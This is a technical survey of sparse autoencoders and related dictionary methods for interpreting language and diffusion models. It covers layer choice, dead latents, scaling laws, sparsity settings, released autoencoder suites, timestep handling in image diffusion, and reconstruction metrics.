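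In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream's vector is shorter than the vector of MLP activations, so training took less compute. They also wanted to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of one feature. The residual stream helps because it adds these parts together.

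Attention outputs seem harder to replace with reconstructions than MLP outputs or the residual stream. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried replacing each of the three in Qwen3-1.7B, and replacing the attention outputs worsened the model's predictions the most. The term "attention output" can refer to activations at different points, however. He and colleagues read them after the attention block's final linear step, whereas McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, read them before that step, where the outputs of the individual attention heads are still separate.

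Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping it would have many features but not yet be specialised in predicting the next token. They also compared the layers of GPT-2 small. Latents from early layers were easier to explain as patterns of tokens, while those from later layers were better at matching concepts that people had labelled, and each affected fewer of the model's output scores. The final layer gave visibly worse latents.

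The effect of layer depth differs between models. In GPT-2 small, the damage from replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased with depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, the damage was small in layers 0 and 1, much larger in layers 2 to 4, and smaller again in later layers.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but predicts a different activation from the one it reads. It reads the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents describe the computation as well as the result. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is linear and easy to calculate. A skip transcoder adds a learned linear map from input to output, so the latents need to represent only the non-linear part. A crosscoder reads and reconstructs several layers together, so a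 feature present in all of them can have one latent instead of one per layer. In McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders, each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder combines the two methods by predicting the MLP outputs of many layers from their inputs. Its number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained this type only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

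### Training text, first tokens and scale

An autoencoder can learn only the features that its training text activates. Most projects use text similar to the model's pretraining data. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base model and continued training them on conversations, with prompts from two public datasets and replies generated by the chat model. This converges faster than training from scratch and makes the two sets of latents directly comparable. Another study, by He and colleagues, also used chat models but trained the autoencoders on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. These pages contain few conversations with an assistant, so features specific to chat may be under-represented, although they found a latent that makes the models refuse more requests. The length of the text also matters. Gao and colleagues used passages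 of only 64 tokens and suspected that this was too short for the most interesting behaviour.

The first token of a text needs separate treatment. In most layers of GPT-2 small, its activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, apparently because attention heads attend to it when they find nothing relevant elsewhere. With a squared-error loss, a few such activations can dominate training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes filtering out activations of extreme length, most of which came from first tokens in two of the models. Gao and colleagues instead scaled every activation to length 1, which gives all tokens equal weight. Even then, replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing those of other tokens, although its relative error was low.

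Activations differ in size between layers, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so a learning rate or sparsity penalty that works at one layer can fail at another. Templeton et al. and McDougall et al. both divide all activations at a site by one constant. This preserves the differences in length between tokens' activation vectors, which scaling each vector to length 1 would remove. After training, developers can build the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that users do not have to rescale anything.

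### Activation outliers and dead latents

A latent gets no gradient from the main loss on inputs where it is inactive. If it is inactive on every input, it is dead: the main loss never updates it, and it wastes a place in the dictionary. A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can make latents die during training, but many are already dead before the first step.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on several kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. The activations of the worst-affected models had outliers, meaning coordinates with large and nearly constant values on every input. To see why these matter, let w be a latent's encoder direction and μ the mean activation. At the start of training,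 when the biases are zero, the pre-activation is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every input. Suppose that one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation on every input, so the latent is always active, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent is never active.

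Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random encoder directions and 100,000 inputs, they derive the share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive as about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives almost none at γ = 1, 30% at γ = 8 and 42% at γ = 20, with a limit of 50%. TopK kills more, because latents with a modest positive offset always lose to those with a larger one. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second.

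Setting the decoder bias to the mean activation, or to a more robust centre such as the geometric median, before training starts can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. The bias can also move to the mean during training, but only slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Centring also improved the surviving latents. On the protein model ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary four times as large captured 73.

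Centring makes less difference for language models, and Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on all the ones they studied. Centring also fails to prevent dead latents when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start of training even after centring. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, solved this problem, but Xiao and Wilson's experiments show that rescaling can change which directions an autoencoder learns.

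### Reviving dead latents

Outliers cannot explain every dead latent in a language model. Gao and colleagues also initialized their bias to the geometric median, but without other precautions, up to 90% of latents died in a dictionary of two million trained on GPT-2 small's activations.

Bricken and colleagues' remedy was resampling, which periodically resets dead latents to point toward inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A later technique, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a training signal by computing a separate reconstruction from them. Gao and colleagues developed a similar method called AuxK. It treats a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without activity. On each input, it takes the main reconstruction's error e = x − x̂ and has the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, produce an estimate ê of that error. The loss becomes

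‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The dead latents thus learn to reconstruct the part of the activation that the live ones miss, which takes about 10% more compute. Gao and colleagues also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

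AuxK does not revive latents that died because of outliers, because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents, and those with permanently negative pre-activations still get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly prevents more latents from dying during training. On one layer of ESM3, AuxK left about 25% of latents dead, while centring left almost none.

### Dictionary width and scaling laws

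In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both studied how large a dictionary to use for a leading language model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so on a fixed budget, more latents means fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the lowest achievable loss fell as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

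They then trained three ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest of the three dictionaries was eight times as wide as the next largest but had only about four times as many live latents. All three had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the training data contained only text. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and was later used in a public demonstration of steering. Rarer concepts got their own latents only in larger dictionaries.

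Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. They fitted the reconstruction error, as a fraction of the variance, to the number of latents n and the number active k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term does not depend on n, and so sets a floor that no amount of widening can get below. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

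| Active latents | Error with 65,536 latents | With 1 million | With 16 million | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 45% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 36% | 28% | 23% | 18% |

With 32 active latents, widening the dictionary 256-fold reduces the error by only a third. Gao and colleagues suspect that the error that widening cannot remove comes from parts of the activations with little or no structure, but say they do not fully understand it.

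Wider dictionaries also take much more compute to train. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as dictionary width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about six times as many tokens and almost 100 times the compute. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence. When they inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

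A lower error is not always worth the expense, since wider dictionaries also tend to split a general latent into several narrower ones.

### Curved activations

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single depth. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version without the floor at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published autoencoders. The benefit of extra width was high at the first layers, fell in the middle and peaked again about five-sixths of the way through. Gao and colleagues used that same relative depth for GPT-4, so their results may overstate the benefit of extra width in the middle layers, where many researchers look for abstract features.

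Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers in how much extra width helps to the shape of the activations. A sum of k directions lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the surface bends away from any such space, which leaves a reconstruction error. In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature predicted how much extra width would help at layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.87, and did better than depth alone.

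The surface's curvature and number of dimensions are correlated in real models, so the researchers used 150 artificial surfaces to separate their effects. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The evidence for an error floor in Gemma itself comes from only six layers, and the published autoencoders with different dictionary sizes also had different training budgets.

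### Choosing L0

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Many papers treat it as a free choice in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low produces the wrong latents.

Suppose features 0 and 1 have perpendicular directions d₀ and d₁, both have a strength of 1, and feature 0 is present in half of the inputs that contain feature 1. If only one latent can be active on these inputs, a latent with the correct direction d₁ leaves an error of 1 whenever feature 0 is present, or 0.5 on average. A latent with the direction d₁ + 0.5d₀ leaves an error of 0.25 every time, so training pushes the latent toward this mixture.

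In artificial data with five features, two of them active on average, an autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the correct directions even though training had started from them. Its latents mixed in positive components of features that tended to occur together and negative components of features that tended to exclude each other. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

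A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true directions. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct latents, whereas raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. These results weaken the comparisons of sparsity rules by reconstruction error, because at a low L0 a dictionary of mixed latents can have a lower error than the correct one.

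Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain some of the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents to detect a labelled concept also did best near 200, which independently supports the measure.

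The measure is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are far too low than for finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, it hardly changed over a wide range of L0. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, which might explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

### The cost of training one dictionary

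Take a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the dimensions that *Qwen-Scope* gives for Qwen3-8B. The encoder and decoder together have

2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million weights

which take up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. One dictionary for each of the model's 36 layers comes to about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model has.

Training the autoencoder takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for a billion tokens. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text takes two operations per parameter and token, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹. On a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the autoencoder would take a little over two hours and the model about 11. Collecting the activations therefore takes more computation than training on them. Stopping the model at the middle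 layer can halve that computation, and several autoencoders can be trained on the same activations. Storing the activations for reuse takes about 8 terabytes per layer.

Because so few latents are active, most of the autoencoder's arithmetic is multiplication by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips these multiplications, which can reduce the computation needed for training by up to a factor of six.

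### Released suites

Anyone studying a popular open model may be able to use existing autoencoders instead of training their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. The table compares the main suites of trained autoencoders.

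| Suite | Models | Sites | Widths | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16K and 65K or 128K, up to 1M at some layers | Several per width | Google's own, 4–16 billion tokens |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, MLP, attention, transcoders | 32K, 128K | Set by TopK | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
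| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | Residual stream, MLP, attention, transcoders, crosscoders | 16K and 256K, up to 1M at four layers | 10 and 100, or 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | Pretraining text, then conversations for chat models |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50, 100 | Qwen's own pretraining text |
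| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Residual stream, MLP, attention (8B: residual stream, layers 0–8) | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | FineWeb-Edu, 5–9 billion tokens |

Gemma Scope 2 is the natural choice for tracing computations across layers or comparing a base model with its chat version. *Qwen-Scope* covers newer models, including some that send each token through only part of the network, but six of the seven are base models. In June 2026, He and colleagues described Qwen3-Instruct SAE and promised to release its weights within months. It was trained on public text, which makes it easier to reproduce than the suites trained on private data.

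The main reasons to train a new autoencoder are that no existing suite covers the model or layer, that the text is specialised, and that the suites don't offer a suitable L0 (the average number of latents active per token). The three newest suites offer L0 values no higher than 160, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on two small models suggest a value of about 200. The right value may differ for larger models, but the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with an L0 of 10 call for particular caution, because autoencoders with that L0 on Gemma 2 2B showed clear signs of mixed latents.

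## Choosing where and when to read a diffusion model

Training a sparse autoencoder on an image diffusion model requires choosing a layer, width and sparsity, as for a language model, and also a denoising step. At each step in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used U-Net model, the narrowest block (the bottleneck) produces a vector of 1,280 activations at each position in an 8 × 8 grid. Generating one image in 50 steps therefore yields 3,200 vectors at that block alone.

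Stable Diffusion also runs its network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. If ε_prompt and ε_empty are the two noise predictions, the model subtracts noise according to

ε_empty + w(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

where a w above 1 pushes the image toward the prompt. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and it means that a researcher also has to choose which of the two passes to read.

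Activations at neighbouring steps are highly correlated. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, about ten apart. Predicting that each recorded activation would equal the previous one explained 57% of the variance, and a fitted linear prediction explained 67%. Training an autoencoder on every step therefore repeats much of the same content, and the autoencoder's latents may reveal little about when a concept entered the image.

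### The blocks of a U-Net

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, avoided having to choose a timestep by training on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in a single step. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. To see what each block contributes, the researchers read its update, which is its output minus its input. They chose the four blocks that affected the image most: one in the shrinking half of the U-Net, one at the bottleneck and two in the expanding half.

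The researchers generated images from 1.5 million captions. Each image gave a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per block, or 384 million vectors per block in total. The autoencoders used TopK, with an extra loss to revive dead latents, and each one was shared across all positions in its block. The researchers varied k with the width fixed at 5,120 latents, four times the size of the activation, and varied the width with k fixed at 10. Explained variance rose with both, so it gave no clear point at which to stop increasing them. The main experiments used 5,120 latents and a k of 160.

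Adding and removing latents by hand suggested that the blocks have different roles. The block in the shrinking half seemed to set the composition, the first block in the expanding half added local details, and the second added colour, texture and style. The bottleneck's role remained unclear, and changing its latents had less effect.

RIEBench, an image-editing benchmark from the same researchers, supports only part of this division. It selects the latents that differ most between two versions of a picture. For changes of colour, material, background and style, the selected latents were mostly from the style block, while for other changes they were mostly from the detail block. Few edits involved latents from the composition block, although that block had strong effects in the manual experiments. The two versions start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their layouts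 may have been too similar for the composition block to matter.

The dictionaries also worked on longer generation processes without further training. Surkov and colleagues applied them to 100 images from SDXL Turbo's four-step process and from SDXL, which took 20 steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and the pattern of active latents quickly stabilised across steps. Adding latents to SDXL's activations also changed its images in recognisable ways. Researchers can therefore save compute by training a dictionary on a one-step model and using it on a slower, related one. But high explained variance does not show that a latent represents the same concept in the early, noisy steps as in the late ones.

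### Separate dictionaries for early, middle and late steps

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how concepts change during generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recorded activations on 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, from the bottleneck and one block on either side of it. They trained a separate dictionary for each combination of step, block, guidance pass and k (10 or 20), 36 in all. Each had 5,120 latents and took about an hour or less to train on one graphics card.

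The first step was the easiest to reconstruct. In the pass with the prompt, the dictionary for the block after the bottleneck, with k = 20, explained 65% of the variance at the first step and 53% at the other two. In the pass with an empty prompt, it explained 78% at the first step.

To see how early the layout forms, the researchers first labeled the latents. They generated images from 40,000 other prompts and used existing vision models to outline and name the objects. They gave a latent an object's name if the area where the latent was active overlapped enough with the object's outline. During a new generation, they could then predict where an object named in the prompt would appear by comparing that noun with the labels of the latents active at each position.

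They scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area the predicted and actual regions share divided by the area they cover together. At the first step, the bottleneck latents scored about 0.26 on 5,000 test prompts. Two regions of equal size with this score share about 41% of their area, so the prediction gives a rough location and not an outline. Even this is notable, because the model's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognisable at this point. By the middle step, the score had nearly levelled off, partly because the reference outlines were often less accurate than the predictions.

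The block after the bottleneck gave the most accurate layouts. The bottleneck itself gave the least accurate ones because its grid is coarser. Latents from the pass with the prompt reconstructed their activations less well than latents from the empty-prompt pass but predicted layouts better, so the activations that are easiest to reconstruct are not always the most informative.

To test whether the latents influence the layout as well as predict it, Tinaz and colleagues also changed the bottleneck activations during generation. To move an object, they added the decoder directions of its latents in one quarter of the grid and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one latent's direction at every position. They tested ten objects in four quarters, and three style concepts (cartoon, sea and sand, and painting) on 1,000 prompts.

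| Stage of intervention | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Random placement would put the object in the chosen quarter 25% of the time. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and a higher value means a larger difference.

Interventions early in generation could move objects, but attempts to change the style rearranged the scene instead. In the middle stage, style edits worked without changing the layout. An attempt to move a book at this stage turned a teacup in the target area into a second book and left the original where it was. Interventions in the final stage changed only minor textures.

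The 78% success rate for final-stage style edits is weak evidence against this because the test was lenient. It used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and counted any increase in similarity to the concept as a success. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage and only 0.006 in the final one. For layout edits, the researchers used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the differences between stages may partly reflect strength rather than timing. They suspect that early edits need to be strong because the U-Net's shortcuts and the empty-prompt pass both carry information around the edited block.

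Concepts also became more distinct from the first step to the last. The labels attached to a single latent became more alike, with a score rising from 0.59 to 0.66, while the average similarity between different latents fell from 0.43 to 0.34. However, some latents were active only at the corners or edges of the image, whatever it showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these latents only fill TopK's fixed quota of active latents.

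The main drawback of separate dictionaries is that latent 1,722 at one step has no built-in relation to latent 1,722 at another, so the researchers had to match latents across steps by comparing their labels.

### Conditioning one dictionary on the step

A single dictionary can cover all steps if the autoencoder also receives the step number. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, did this for PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. Before encoding an activation x from step t, their method rescales and shifts it:

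x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift. It is initialized with the weights PixArt uses to adjust its activations to the denoising step. The same latents can then describe activations throughout denoising, even as their average and typical size change.

The researchers trained one autoencoder per block on 80,000 captioned images, to which they added varying amounts of noise. Each training run took 40 hours on eight graphics cards. Conditioning on the step reduced the squared error on new images by about a fifth, from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but barely raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions raised this similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962 without conditioning.

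Huang and colleagues also replaced real activations with reconstructions during generation and measured the images' FID, a statistical distance from real photographs (lower is better). The FID was 7.30 for the unmodified model, 10.49 with reconstruction at block 4, 8.92 at block 10, 7.64 at block 27 and 7.34 at block 28.

Step conditioning did not help consistently. In the main comparison, the conditioned autoencoder had an FID of 7.45 and the plain one 7.93 (lower is better), but at block 27 the plain one did better, with 7.34 against 7.64. A small change in FID can also hide important damage. In FLUX.1-dev, another diffusion transformer, the conditioned autoencoder raised FID only from 10.09 to 10.13, but a score for giving objects the colours named in the prompt fell from 0.612 to 0.549. The plain autoencoder reduced that score further, to 0.489.

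An earlier version of *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latents change abruptly at the step when outlines appear. This fits the view that generation moves from coarse structure to fine detail.

### One dictionary for whole trajectories

Another option is to join the activations from all the recorded steps at one position into a single long vector, called a trajectory, and train one dictionary on that. Each latent then has its own time course. But because most content carries over from step to step, the latents tend to spread across the whole process. The residualized temporal autoencoder (ReSAE) of Yeung and colleagues removes the predictable part before training. With aᵢ as the normalised activation at recorded step i, it uses

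rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where linear regression on the training images supplies Wᵢ and bᵢ, separately for each position. The autoencoder receives the first activation and the five residuals, (a₀, r₁, …, r₅).

Suppose that activations were single numbers and that each step kept 90% of the previous value. A concept that enters with strength 1 at the third recorded step gives the activations

0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73

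The residuals, with the first activation in front, are

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

A latent trained on the activations has to represent four non-zero values, but a latent trained on the residuals represents only one, when the concept enters. Running the linear prediction forward from the decoder direction of a latent recovers that latent's full time course.

The dictionary was trained on 3.2 million trajectories from 50,000 images, recorded at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It had 3,840 latents, with an average of 50 active per trajectory. For 64% of the latents, at least 60% of the effect occurred in one transition between recorded steps. The figure was 4% for a dictionary trained on trajectories that still contained their predictable part.

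To test whether the latents show when a change occurs, the researchers switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps during generation. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the step from the difference between these latents and those from a run without the switch. Chance accuracy is 25%. The table shows the results for four designs with similar numbers of active latents.

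| Design | Switch located, all latents | Switch located, five latents | Variance of raw activations explained | Variance of residuals explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole trajectories, nothing removed | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate dictionaries per step, on residuals | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One shared dictionary for single steps | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

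ReSAE trades some accuracy on the raw activations for a better description of what changes. An early switch alters the image more than a late one, so a classifier could predict the step from the size of the change alone. When the researchers eliminated this clue, the classifier's accuracy rose to 54% with ReSAE but fell to 27% with the trajectory dictionary with nothing removed.

The timing of a switch can also be inferred without a classifier, by taking the five latents that changed most and checking when each one normally acts. This method identified the correct step in 60% of the 1,160 cases with ReSAE and in 25% with the other trajectory dictionary, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition.

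Separate dictionaries did best when the classifier could use all latents, because each latent belongs to one step and its activity reveals that step. With only five latents, they did about as well as ReSAE, and they cannot follow a concept from step to step. In DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given class, ReSAE located a change of class with 62% accuracy using five latents, compared with 54% for a step-conditioned dictionary modelled on *TIDE* (chance is 33%). Removing the size of the change eliminated this lead.

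The prompt-switch test measures what ReSAE was designed to do, and most differences in steering between the designs were within the margin of error. The study also covers only one layer per model and one training run per design. ReSAE is a good choice for studying when a concept enters an image, but it can't encode anything until it has the whole trajectory, so it can't monitor an image as it forms. A dictionary for a single step is enough for an edit at that step only. A shared dictionary is simpler for an intervention throughout generation. SAeUron, a method for erasing concepts, trains one on activations from all denoising steps.

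### Which layers represent which concepts

The best layer also depends on the concept. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram ran photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's activations over all image positions, which discards information about where things are. They then trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on these averages.

On photographs of cats and dogs, bottleneck latents grouped animals by pose or position, such as dogs seen from the side. Latents from the second block of the expanding half often responded to a particular breed, and those from the third block responded to textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, which contains more varied objects, the bottleneck latents already separated classes such as elephants and sailing ships, presumably because their outlines are so different.

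Kim and colleagues measured the purity of each latent by taking the ten photographs that activated it most and computing the standard deviation of their class labels. A lower value is meant to indicate a purer latent. On Caltech-101 the difference was clear: the bottleneck scored 9.4 and the second expanding block scored 21.3. On the pet photographs, the two layers scored 9.5 and 8.6. This is weak evidence, because the measure depends on how the classes are numbered, and ten random photographs from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10.

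Classifiers trained on the same layers give stronger support, identifying the breed with 89% accuracy from the second expanding block and 70% from the bottleneck. Breeds were easiest to recognise with very little noise, at level 25 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. For Caltech-101, the purest bottleneck latents came from noise level 200.

In a diffusion transformer, the middle block gave purer latents than earlier or later ones, and a classifier trained on it also reached 89%. Huang and colleagues instead recommend the next-to-last block of PixArt, because reconstruction there does little damage to the image. But an error at that point passes through only one more block, so low damage does not show that the block is rich in concepts.

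### The residual stream of FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. They used Schnell, a version that can generate an image in one step, and read the residual stream, mainly at a layer halfway through the model.

Standard training failed, leaving more than 99% of the latents dead even with the AuxK loss that Gao and colleagues developed to prevent this. The autoencoders could still explain over 60% of the variance because a few dozen directions contained most of it, so the reconstruction score was good even though the dictionary was nearly useless. Whitening the activations, which Simon and colleagues also needed for a genomic model, cut the share of dead latents to below 30%. Simply centring each coordinate and dividing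 it by its standard deviation worked about as well.

The researchers compared their autoencoders with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary from real activations instead of learning directions by gradient descent. ITDA goes through the data and adds any activation that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. It encodes a new activation by searching for a good combination of dictionary entries, much as matching pursuit does. Building a dictionary takes minutes. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders of similar size.

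To compare interpretability, Shabalin and colleagues showed a vision-language model images with a latent's active areas marked in blue and asked it to describe the pattern. The model then judged whether the description fitted individual images. Sparse autoencoder latents and ITDA entries scored about equally, and both did better than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. Manual inspection showed that ITDA entries mostly captured general properties such as colours and textures, while the autoencoder's latents more often captured objects such as hats and faces, a difference the scores did not reflect.

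Steering with these latents worked only when the prompt was related to the concept. For example, a latent for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering during the first five of seven steps gave good results, but steering during all seven caused visible artefacts. *D-Scope* (2026) continues research on this type of model.

### Diffusion models that write text

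Some language models also generate by denoising. They start with a sequence of masked positions, predict all the missing tokens at once, keep some of the predictions and mask the rest again, and repeat until no masks remain. Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, and each token's activation depends only on earlier text. In a diffusion language model, attention runs in both directions, so a token's activation can keep changing after the token is fixed.

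A researcher has to decide whether to read activations at positions that are still masked or at those that already contain a token. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders for the two cases on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They masked random proportions of ordinary text and recorded the residual stream at six layers of each model. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 latents.

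In early layers, replacing the activations with their reconstructions sometimes improved the diffusion models' predictions, especially when few latents were active. The effect was absent or much weaker in comparable left-to-right models. This improvement should not be taken as evidence that the reconstructions are faithful, since a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged.

Steering at L0 = 80 also scored higher in Dream than in the left-to-right model Qwen-2.5-7B at five of six layers, on a measure that combines the strength of the intended concept with the fluency of the text. The gap was largest at the deepest layer, where Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen −0.02. But steering was applied to Dream again at each of 30 denoising steps, so the difference may not come from better latents.

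Wang and colleagues used the latents to study the order in which Dream fills in tokens. Dream solved 8% of 800 school mathematics problems when it filled in tokens in a random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that start with the most confident predictions. With those two orders, the latents at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while latents in deep layers kept changing after their tokens were fixed. With the random order, the latents changed less throughout. Three orders are too few to establish that the changes in the latents cause the better answers.

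Dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained for it, except at the deepest of the six layers. There, the base dictionary caused a much larger rise in loss when the model was answering instructions.

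## Measuring how much the dictionary captures

After training, a researcher needs to know how closely the reconstructions match the activations and how well the model works when the reconstructions replace them. The usual measures can give conflicting results, and one of them can show near-perfect accuracy for a poor dictionary.

### FVU, splice cost and loss recovered

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the total variance of the activations:

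FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over many inputs. An autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly has an FVU of 0%, and one that always returns the mean has an FVU of 100%. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

To measure how replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions affects the model, a researcher runs the model on new text, runs it again with the reconstructions in place of one layer's activations, and calculates how much the prediction loss rises. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose from 3.11 to 3.20, which means about 9% higher perplexity.

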